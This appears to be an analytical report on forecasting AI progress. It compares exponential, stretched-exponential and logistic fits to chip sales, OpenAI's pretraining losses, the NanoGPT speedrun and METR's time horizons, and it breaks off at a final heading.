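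Nvidia's quarterly sales were nearly flat in 2022, staying between 71,000 and 77,000 H100 equivalents from the second quarter on. They rose almost sixfold during 2023 and then grew about 2.7-fold a year, reaching 2.4 million in the third quarter of 2025. The table shows how much growth each curve would have forecast for the following year when fitted to the logarithms of these figures. Time zero for the stretched exponential is the start of 2022 or 2023, to match the data.

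| Curve | Fitted to data from Q2 2022 | Fitted to data from Q1 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.3× | 3.2× |
| Stretched exponential | 3.0× (β = 0.88) | 1.9× (β = 0.46) |
| Logistic | 1.7× | 1.4× |

Whether the fits show a slowdown depends on whether the data include three extra quarters at the start. With data starting in 2023, the stretched exponential's bend is more than five standard errors from a straight line. With data starting in 2022, it is less than one, because the flat quarters before the surge offset the slower growth after it. The logistic fits the shorter series enough better than the exponential to justify its extra parameter, but in the longer series the improvement only roughly offsets the extra parameter.

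Quarterly sales across the industry have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. An exponential fitted only to Nvidia's sales from 2024 onwards comes closest to that rate, at 2.7-fold. The logistic fitted from 2023 does worst, because its ceiling is about 4 million H100 equivalents a quarter, which Nvidia would pass within seven months if its sales grew at the industry's rate.

A logistic fit made in the autumn of 2024 would have been much further off. Using the seven quarters of data from 2023 on, it would have put Nvidia's ceiling at about 850,000 H100 equivalents a quarter, barely above sales at the time. In the next quarter Nvidia began selling its Blackwell chips in volume, and quarterly sales jumped to 1.24 million. The fitted ceiling reflected the end of one chip generation, much as a logistic fit to Intel's chip density could reflect the end of one manufacturing technology.

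In late 2026, Epoch AI saw some evidence that growth in chip sales had slowed further since 2024, but the evidence was not statistically significant, and the slowdown might have reflected a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had started to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of its July quarter.

Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier would have revealed the first slowdown without a fitted curve. Nvidia's sales grew 5.8-fold in the year to the end of 2023 and 2.8-fold in the following year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction, which is unlikely to explain so large a change. In January 2026, Epoch AI still described the whole period with a single exponential, at 3.3-fold a year. It did not report separate rates for 2023 and the following years until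 October.

### Construction times and the longest useful training run

A forecast based on known limits can date a slowdown before it appears in the data. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would soon slow because larger projects take longer. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a large data centre takes one to three years and a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors also want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. After allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035.

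These dates fit a simple equation. Let x be the number of orders of magnitude by which the stock of compute has grown since 2025, and g its initial growth rate, 0.34 orders of magnitude a year. If a step that used to take one year takes 1 + x years, then

dx/dt = g/(1 + x), and x = √(1 + 2gt) − 1.

A trillion-dollar cluster requires x = 1.8, which this curve reaches after about ten years. The curve is exactly a stretched exponential with β = 0.5 and time zero about a year and a half before the start. Its growth rate has halved by late 2029, when the first tenfold increase is complete. Both β and time zero come from a causal argument, because a short AI data series is not enough to determine them.

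The slowdown has not appeared so far. Brockman, by now OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. The construction times were about right, since developers build gigawatt-scale data centres in about two years. But companies can start several projects at once, or avoid the wait by renting. Anthropic agreed to rent all of its competitor xAI's Colossus 1 data centre for up to $15 billion a year, together with part of a second one.

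Construction schedules also help with short-term forecasts, because analysts can follow sites through permits and satellite images. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current record is Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's June 2026 schedule shows no site exceeding that until October 2027, when the trend implies 3.9 million. The record would then be about 60% below trend, enough to trigger almost any slowdown alarm. But Meta's Hyperion is due to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would cut the gap to about 30%. A forecaster who knows the schedule can therefore expect most of the shortfall to be temporary. An untracked site could also fill the gap, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers only an estimated 44% of global AI compute.

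The length of training runs is also limited, because hardware and algorithms keep improving and a developer that starts too early is stuck with worse ones. If a model must be finished by a fixed date, a run of T years gets computing time proportional to T, but its technology is T years old by the deadline. If technology improves exponentially at a rate r per year, the run's effective compute is proportional to T · exp(−rT), which is greatest at T = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and the best length is about 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

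Training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, they would reach this limit around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Companies could compensate by using more chips at once, though the limits on chip supply make that harder.

Given the scatter in the frontier series, curve fitting would take at least three and a half years or so to detect that fall from 5-fold to 3.6-fold growth, even if the forecaster knew the old trend exactly. If they had to estimate the trend from data since 2020, the delay would double to about seven years, putting detection in the mid-2030s. The causal forecast may be wrong by two years in either direction, but it was available before the event. It can also be checked directly by seeing whether run lengths stop increasing.

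### How a known limit on money helps a logistic fit

Money is the most obvious possible limit on AI compute. Companies were on course to spend close to $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026, almost one percent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of five of them would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Spending would not necessarily stop growing then, because companies can borrow or raise capital. In August, a study of Anthropic's expansion concluded that financing was unlikely to be the first obstacle.

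A logistic fitted to spending that still grows at a steady rate cannot determine the ceiling. Suppose a forecaster judges from outside evidence that spending on AI infrastructure will level off at between 3% and 10% of world output. Current spending is a third of the lower ceiling and a tenth of the higher one. With current growth fixed at 70% a year, the logistic equation puts the inflection point in 2027 for the lower ceiling, when yearly growth would be about 50%, and in 2030 for the higher one, when it would be about 35%. Uncertainty of more than a factor of three in the ceiling therefore shifts the date by only about three years.

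Forecasting from a known limit works only if the ceiling is real and no other limit binds first. Carey's experience in 2018 illustrates the risk that another limit will bind first. The ceiling itself is also hard to identify. Based on the Manhattan Project, Carey took one percent of GDP as the most the US government might spend, but investment in AI computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026. If AI greatly accelerates economic growth, the ceiling will rise. Epoch AI argues that without such acceleration, frontier developers could not sustain fourfold growth once they had no more room to gain share, because total AI spending would have to more than double every year.

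Electric power has not caused a visible slowdown either. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts, and the company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, slightly more slowly than before. More efficient chips would make computing power grow faster than that.

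### What a compute slowdown would do to capabilities

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how a compute slowdown would affect METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In its model, companies use compute both to train AI models and to run the experiments that improve algorithms. If the time horizon is a power of training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute, then the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

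They apply this to OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. A model with a 50% chance of completing a month-long task would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress needed to reach them falls in the period of slow growth.

Any two steady exponentials have growth rates in a constant ratio, so the two trends alone cannot establish this relationship. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A tenfold increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon almost threefold, with a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families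 and tests. Whitfill and colleagues combined this result with an estimate that algorithmic progress grows almost in proportion to experimental compute. Together, they imply that the time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. In OpenAI's historical trends, that ratio is close to one.

The evidence is limited to two model families, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues think the levelling off may have occurred because Llama's developers trained models of every size on the same amount of data. Correcting for that raised the explained share to 95%. If returns to compute do diminish, the delays would be longer.

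The most important assumption is that compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues include a growing number of human researchers, halving compute growth still reduces time-horizon growth by about 45%. But their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems do the research and speed up progress without a matching increase in compute. If that happened, capabilities could keep accelerating through a compute slowdown, and a forecaster who had correctly detected the slowdown would still get the capability forecast wrong.

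## Algorithmic progress: an apparent plateau that ended in 2026

Estimates of algorithmic progress come from comparing models that usually differ in other ways too. The pretraining losses OpenAI published in November 2026 look like a more direct record. They barely changed for almost three years, then fell steeply. A curve with a floor, fitted at the end of 2025, would have suggested that pretraining had little room left to improve.

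### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Many estimates start from a scaling law, which relates pretraining loss to compute:

loss = E + B · (A · C)^(−α)

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. E is the floor, the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, and B and α are constants. The product A · C is effective compute. Doubling A lowers the loss as much as doubling C does. A researcher who knows E, B and α can solve for A from a model's loss and training compute.

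In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a law of this kind to more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. Their main model assumes that efficiency grows at a constant rate, so it gives a single average and cannot show a slowdown. The average is also imprecise, even with eleven years of data. If the growth rate fell by half, the halving time would rise to 16 months, which is only just outside the interval.

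In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) questioned whether algorithmic progress has a single rate. Earlier work implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. When they tested the main innovations in small models and added others from the literature, they could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, whose advantage increases with compute. Allowing for this, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold.

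Under the scaling law, a new method's advantage can grow with compute. If an old method has α = 0.10 and a new one has α = 0.12, with the same floor, switching reduces the compute needed by a factor that grows in proportion to C^0.2. A hundredfold increase in compute makes this factor 2.5 times as large, without any further research. So a slowdown in compute would also appear as a slowdown in algorithmic progress, even if researchers kept finding improvements at the same pace.

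Better data also contribute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took an openly published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. A halving time of eight months implies 2.8-fold a year.

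Patel and Han could not compare the models by pretraining loss, because the models were trained on different texts, so they used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which added noise. They also doubt that the split between data and recipes holds for large models. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully selected text, while many improvements to the recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible. The largest known training run used about 50 million times as much compute as these experiments.

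These studies provide one average rate, a gain that varies with scale, and a comparison of seven yearly recipes. None of them gives forecasters a series long enough to usefully fit a curve that allows for a slowdown.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that AI developers use it as a shared measure of progress. The values are log-perplexities, which average how surprised a base model is by each token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text. OpenAI measured all the models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026) lists the values in the chart:

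| Date | Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
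| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 |

A log-perplexity of 0.986 corresponds to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.761 to choosing among 2.1.

METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 named entries, leaving out the internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the earlier trend. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

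### What the three curves would have forecast at the end of 2025

Outsiders couldn't have fitted curves to this series at the time, because OpenAI had not released it. But its own staff could have, and the values now make it possible to calculate what they would have found. Because loss falls, the growth curves apply to its reciprocal, 1/loss. On a pure exponential, loss then falls by a constant percentage a year, and on a stretched exponential with β below 1, by a shrinking one. A logistic curve for 1/loss is the same as

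loss = F + D · exp(−kt),

where F is a floor that loss approaches and D is its initial distance from the floor. The scaling law predicts this same shape when effective compute grows at a steady rate, so a forecaster would have had a theoretical reason to choose it.

The next table shows each curve's forecast for November 2026, based on the eight values up to December 2025. Time zero for the stretched exponential is March 2022.

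| Curve | Forecast for November 2026 | Excess over GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.858 | 0.097 |
| Stretched exponential (β about 0.25) | 0.883 | 0.122 |
| Logistic (floor about 0.890) | 0.890 | 0.129 |

All three forecasts were far too high, but those from the stretched exponential and logistic were worse than the exponential's. Both curves had fit the earlier data much better, reducing the squared errors by about three-quarters relative to the exponential. With eight data points, AIC and BIC require a reduction of less than a quarter to justify one extra parameter. A rule that flags a slowdown when β is reliably below 1 would have flagged one with 99% confidence.

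The decline in loss had slowed, from 0.073 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to only 0.025 over the following two and three-quarter years. The false alarm came from assuming that this slowdown would last. The logistic fit put the floor at 0.890, with a 95% range extending down to only about 0.855, and GPT-5.5 was below that range by April 2026. The stretched exponential has no floor above zero, but it implied that reaching a loss of 0.761 would take more than a century, and OpenAI reached it in eleven months.

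Nearly all the evidence for the bend came from one model, GPT-3.5. Without it, the other seven values fall by about 0.010 a year in an almost straight line. β also depended on the date chosen as time zero, as it did for world population. If the forecaster counts from mid-2020, when GPT-3 appeared, even a β close to zero doesn't bend the curve enough to match the data, and the forecast drops to about 0.87.

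GPT-4.5 was early evidence against the fitted floor, because its loss of 0.876 in February 2025 was already below it. No later model beat that loss for a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes the low loss to GPT-4.5's larger size. The next models in the series had higher losses, so part of the plateau came from which models OpenAI chose to release. A straight line through only the record-setting models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 would have forecast about 0.81 for November 2026, closer to the actual loss than any of the three curves in the table.

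The one advantage of the bending curves was that their errors showed up sooner. They fit the old data so closely that their 95% forecast ranges were narrow, and GPT-5.5 fell outside them in April 2026. The exponential's wider range included every new model until GPT-6 Astra in September. A forecaster who trusted the plateau but kept checking new models against it would have found the mistake within about four months.

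### Loss mixes compute with algorithms

In the scaling law, loss depends on the product A · C, so we cannot tell from the record whether better algorithms, better data or more compute caused a change. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same chart with training FLOP instead of time on the horizontal axis. If the points lay on one smooth curve, compute would explain the fall in loss. Lower losses for newer models at the same compute would be evidence of algorithmic progress.

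The unknown floor adds a second problem. Suppose that α is 0.15. The fall from GPT-5.2's 0.888 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 then requires these increases in effective compute:

| Assumed floor E | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8× |
| 0.5 | 14× |
| 0.7 | 1,800× |

Lowering the loss by a given amount takes more progress as the loss nears its floor, E. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the unknown floor among four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Without an estimate of E, nobody can convert the 2026 acceleration into a rate of algorithmic progress. The acceleration does not depend on the floor, however, and assuming a higher floor makes the 2026 fall look even steeper compared with earlier years.

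The same calculation casts doubt on whether algorithms ever reached a plateau. The fall in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 implies that effective compute grew only 1.2-fold if the loss floor is zero, or 2.3-fold if it is 0.7. If algorithmic efficiency had improved threefold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, it alone would have raised effective compute about 20-fold. OpenAI may have used better methods to train base models with much less compute than GPT-4, instead of lowering the loss. Its methods may also have improved more slowly than Epoch AI assumes. The loss record cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

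The record doesn't include progress made after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model by rewarding successful answers. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from this later training, except for GPT-4.5's larger size. A forecaster who concluded from flat loss that overall AI progress was slowing would have made a second mistake.

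### Why loss began to fall faster

One possible cause is that AI systems had started to speed up the research. In a footnote reported by 日本時事新聞, Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute and only part of it to automation, though he says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. OpenAI stated in a separate report that people had come up with all the ideas that the pretraining staff considered important for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the same report, some staff had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and some said that it had supplied a key insight.

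Given this timing, AI-generated ideas are unlikely to have caused the first part of the fall. Loss had already dropped from 0.888 to 0.783 by the release of GPT-6 Astra, more than four-fifths of the way to GPT-6.2 Astra's loss. AI could still have helped earlier by writing code and running experiments faster.

Evidence about Anthropic is more favourable to the AI explanation. METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks AI research done by AI probably caused most of the speedup. But the estimate is for a different company, and its measure includes training after the base model.

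A second explanation is that OpenAI released a backlog of human research all at once. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong points out that Brockman described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. METR's trend bends at almost exactly the time of that model. gw calls the backlog explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR's report for leaving it out.

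gw combines it with a third explanation, that OpenAI resumed scaling. On this account, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved the technical problems, it had far more compute available than its last large run had used, and it could increase the size of its models several times in quick succession. Outside estimates put the length of the largest runs at three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra leave enough time for overlapping runs.

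A temporary backlog can produce a sharp break with no lasting change in the pace of research. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a similar effect under possible limits on pretraining. A company that keeps discovering better methods without using them can return quickly to something close to its old trend once it starts using them. If OpenAI had such a backlog, the steep fall of 2026 should ease once the company has used its stored-up ideas and spare compute, and extending the line of 0.156 a year would be as misleading as extending the plateau was.

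The explanations make different predictions. If AI research assistance is the main cause, loss should keep falling quickly, perhaps even faster as the assistants improve. If resumed scaling is the main cause, the new models should lie on the old curve in Raschka's proposed chart. The difference matters soon because Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's level, log-perplexity would reach 0.70 in about five months on the 2026 trend, but in almost three years on the earlier trend.

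### Doubts about the measurement

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI trends, suggested that the shape of OpenAI's chart might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample of code is small.

The most specific reason to doubt the plateau is a change in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k from GPT-4o on. Log-perplexity is an average per token. If o200k divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so the average rises even if the model predicts the code equally well. The switch could have hidden real progress in 2024.

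Suppose that o200k produces five percent fewer tokens on OpenAI's code and that the company did not correct for this. Converting the three oldest entries to the new scale then steepens the decline up to the end of 2025 from 0.022 to about 0.039 a year, and reduces the acceleration from sevenfold to fourfold. Part of the plateau would have been an artefact, but a tokenizer change in May 2024 cannot explain a break in February 2026. For the break to be an artefact too, the measurement would have to have changed again at that date. Larsen and colleagues warn that new tokenizers or training objectives could shift perplexity in this way, but they do not claim that this happened in 2026.

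The small sample is a weaker objection than it seems, because OpenAI tested every model on the same code. An unusually easy or difficult sample affects all the scores similarly, so it matters less when comparing them. The fall also continued through five successive entries after GPT-5.2 and totaled 0.127, more than six times the typical scatter around the earlier straight-line trend.

A change in the training data is harder to rule out. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as something developers adjust. If OpenAI increased that share in 2026, or added code resembling its own, loss on this sample would fall faster than loss on other text. The published series has no sample of ordinary prose for comparison.

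### Anthropic's loss curve

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss curve beside OpenAI's. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks to basing limits on it. According to METR's reading of the new data, reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

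The two companies used different test data, so the levels and slopes of their curves are not directly comparable, but the difference in shape is still informative. If the whole industry had been running out of useful text or nearing a limit on how well models can predict text, Anthropic's curve should have flattened too. It kept falling, which suggests that the plateau came from OpenAI's own decisions and difficulties, as gw argues. The continued fall also makes it slightly more plausible that the plateau is purely a measurement artefact in OpenAI's series, since that too would affect only one company.

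At the end of 2025, a second developer's curve would have been more useful than a better fit to OpenAI's eight values, because it would have given reason to doubt a shared ceiling before OpenAI's loss started to fall again.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public contests avoid some of these problems. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, participants race to train a small language model on eight H100 chips until it roughly matches the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The target and the hardware stay fixed, so shorter times measure algorithmic progress almost directly, although they also reflect faster software.

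Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the records since January 2025. By that month, the record time had already fallen from 45 minutes to 214 seconds, a 12.6-fold gain in about seven months. By October 2026 it was 39.9 seconds, another 5.4-fold gain in about 21 months. The halving time had lengthened from about two months to about nine, a clear slowdown. Brunborg then set a record of 6.7 seconds, a sixfold gain in one step and more than all the previous records since January 2025 combined.

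A test for structural breaks had also found a slowdown when progress is measured by record number. In a plot of the logarithm of training time against the logarithm of record number, the slope changed most clearly at record 12, from −0.80 to −0.53. Each doubling of the number of records cut the time by 43% before that point and by 31% after it. With nearly 100 records already set, the second slope implies that the time would not fall from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds until about record 2,900, but Brunborg achieved that reduction with a single record.

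Progress per record and progress per year can disagree because records arrive at an uneven pace. If the training time is proportional to n^(−s), where n is the number of records so far, its yearly rate of decline is

s · (records per year)/n.

If the same number of records is set each year, this rate falls as n grows, so progress slows even if s never changes. If the total number of records doubles every year, the time falls by a constant percentage a year. Yearly progress can be faster even with a lower s if enough additional people or AI agents take part. Record 12 was set in the contest's first seven months, when the time was falling faster per year than at any point from January 2025 until Brunborg's record.

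Participants also decide what counts as one record, since they can submit several improvements separately or together. Apart from the last two, about three-quarters of the improvements since January 2025 were smaller than 2%, and a few came from newer versions of PyTorch, a standard software library. The record just before Brunborg's combined at least half a dozen changes and cut the time by 41%. In a fit by record number, that 41% cut and a 0.2% improvement count as equal steps.

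METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) classified the contributions of people and AI agents. It treats Muon, the optimizer introduced in record 3, as a breakthrough. Deep ideas also came later, such as Paired Head Attention in record 58. It reduced training time by only 3.1%, so the depth of an idea is a poor guide to the size of its effect. The classification dates from April 2026 and does not cover Brunborg's record.

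METR also names several problems with using the contest as evidence about AI research. Agents may have seen the relevant ideas in their training data, so it is hard to know what they invented. The public history includes only successful attempts, so a rise in failures would not show up. Methods that help a model with 124 million parameters may not help a frontier model.

Brunborg's record illustrates the problem of scale. His method uses processors that had been mostly idle to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of text. The table lists which tokens usually follow a given sequence, and the model learns how much to rely on it. This helps most with phrases that a small model sees too rarely to learn. A much larger model trained on far more text would already know many of them. A second problem is that part of the gain comes from using spare hardware, which counts as progress when measured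 by elapsed time but not by a strict count of operations.

A bending curve fitted to the speedrun in September 2026 would have described its past correctly. Progress had slowed, both per record and per year, and nothing in the earlier times pointed to a sixfold gain. Extrapolating the curve requires assuming that future improvements will resemble past ones.

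## The dispute over a sigmoid fit to AI capabilities

Loss and training speed leave out much of what developers do to improve a model. Scores on practical tasks reflect the combined effect of compute, algorithms, data and post-training. A slowdown in any of these should eventually show up in the scores, but the scores alone are not enough to identify which one caused it. Published work also disagrees about whether a sigmoid or an exponential better fits the growth in capabilities, and results from models released since then have settled part of the dispute.

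### METR's time horizons

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled professionals on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, then had AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the chance of success against how long the tasks take the professionals. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The curve describes how one model's success varies with task length, so it has no bearing on whether progress over time is logistic.

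METR then plots the logarithms of the frontier models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out that the release dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the method does not build in exponential growth. On METR's original 170 tasks, the horizon doubled every 196 days, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days. METR (2026) also reports doubling times of 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024, so growth was speeding up.

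METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects a logistic trend for two reasons. METR had seen no sign of slowing, and when a logistic is fitted only to the curve's early, exponential-looking part, small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

### The case for a sigmoid

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the slowdown was already visible. They took 15 frontier models from METR's data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve to the horizons in minutes. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, so typical errors were about 5 and 18 minutes respectively.

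Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation. In their account, the gains from larger models and more data began to run out around 2023, and a new technique then kept capabilities growing. Developers trained models to reason through a problem step by step before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Their model of this is

horizon = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r),

where b is base capability, r is reasoning capability (zero for models without it), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time. Because the two multiply, a new technology can prop up the growth of the whole while an older one levels off. When they fitted this to METR's results, base capability had its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own in June 2026. Without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, capabilities would then level off.

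They acknowledged that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, that their two-component model has more parameters than METR's line, and that their comparison with METR's curve is not rigorous. They considered continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are. *Position*, the later version for the machine-learning conference ICML, repeats that aim and calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts. Its subtitle states that capabilities are not increasing exponentially, whereas the preprint's title had left that as a question.

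Their mathematical argument is weaker than it looks. They prove that a product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially, then more slowly, and finally levels off. In that simplified product, all k components grow from the start, so the whole grows at rate k until the first one saturates, then at about k − 1, and so on down to zero. Growth is therefore fastest at the beginning, whereas METR's horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. The model they fitted to the data can speed up, because its term 1 + γ₂r stays close to 1 until reasoning becomes important, but the theorem leaves that term out.

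### How the choice of scale produced the slowdown

Ge and colleagues give the date of the inflection point but not the ceiling. Refitting their curve to METR's original estimates, with the inflection point on 6 June 2025, gives a ceiling of about 3.5 hours and also shows which models influenced the fit.

The refitted curve passes within about five minutes of the two newest models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but it puts GPT-4's horizon at 16 seconds, while METR estimated 5.4 minutes. That is a large error on a logarithmic scale, a factor of 20, but on the raw scale it is only five minutes, no worse than missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by four percent. For GPT-2, the curve gives less than a thousandth of a second, while METR estimated about two seconds. Because the fit minimizes squared errors in minutes, neither miss affects it much, so six years of earlier growth have almost no influence on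 the result.

The same effect explains most of the exponential's poor score. When METR's straight line is fitted to the 15 models, the four newest account for about 96% of the squared error in minutes. All four lie above the line, by a third to a half. The exponential scored badly because recent models outperformed it, which is evidence of acceleration.

METR's uncertainty estimates support fitting the logarithms of time horizons rather than the raw values. Its 95% interval was 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The errors are roughly proportional to the horizon, at about a factor of two in each direction, whereas least squares on raw values works best when errors are about the same number of minutes for every model. A curve that comes within five minutes of a horizon as uncertain as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's is mostly fitting noise.

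The next table fits each curve on both scales to the same 15 models. Time zero for the stretched exponential is GPT-2's release.

| Fit | Result |
|---|---|
| Exponential, logarithms | Doubling about every 200 days |
| Stretched exponential, logarithms | β about 1.4, so growth is speeding up |
| Logistic, logarithms | No finite ceiling |
| Exponential, minutes | Mean squared error about 80 |
| Logistic, minutes | Mean squared error about 30, ceiling 3.5 hours |

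Fitting both curves in minutes cuts the sigmoid's advantage from more than twelvefold to less than threefold. The sigmoid would still score much better on AIC and BIC, so an automatic rule applied to the raw values would have flagged a slowdown. When fitted to the logarithms, neither curve that can bend shows a slowdown. The stretched exponential bends upwards, which reduces the squared error by nearly half compared with the straight line.

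The errors Ge and colleagues report for their other models also show that their comparison cannot rank curve shapes. A version of the two-component model with exponential components had a mean squared error of 2,875, over eight times that of METR's plain exponential. Yet it can almost reproduce the plain exponential if γ₂ is close to zero, so it should fit at least about as well. It scored worse because they fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks, and only then measured its error in minutes. Their version with logistic components scored 204, which partly reflects the same mismatch between the fitting data and the error measure.

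### How the forecasts turned out

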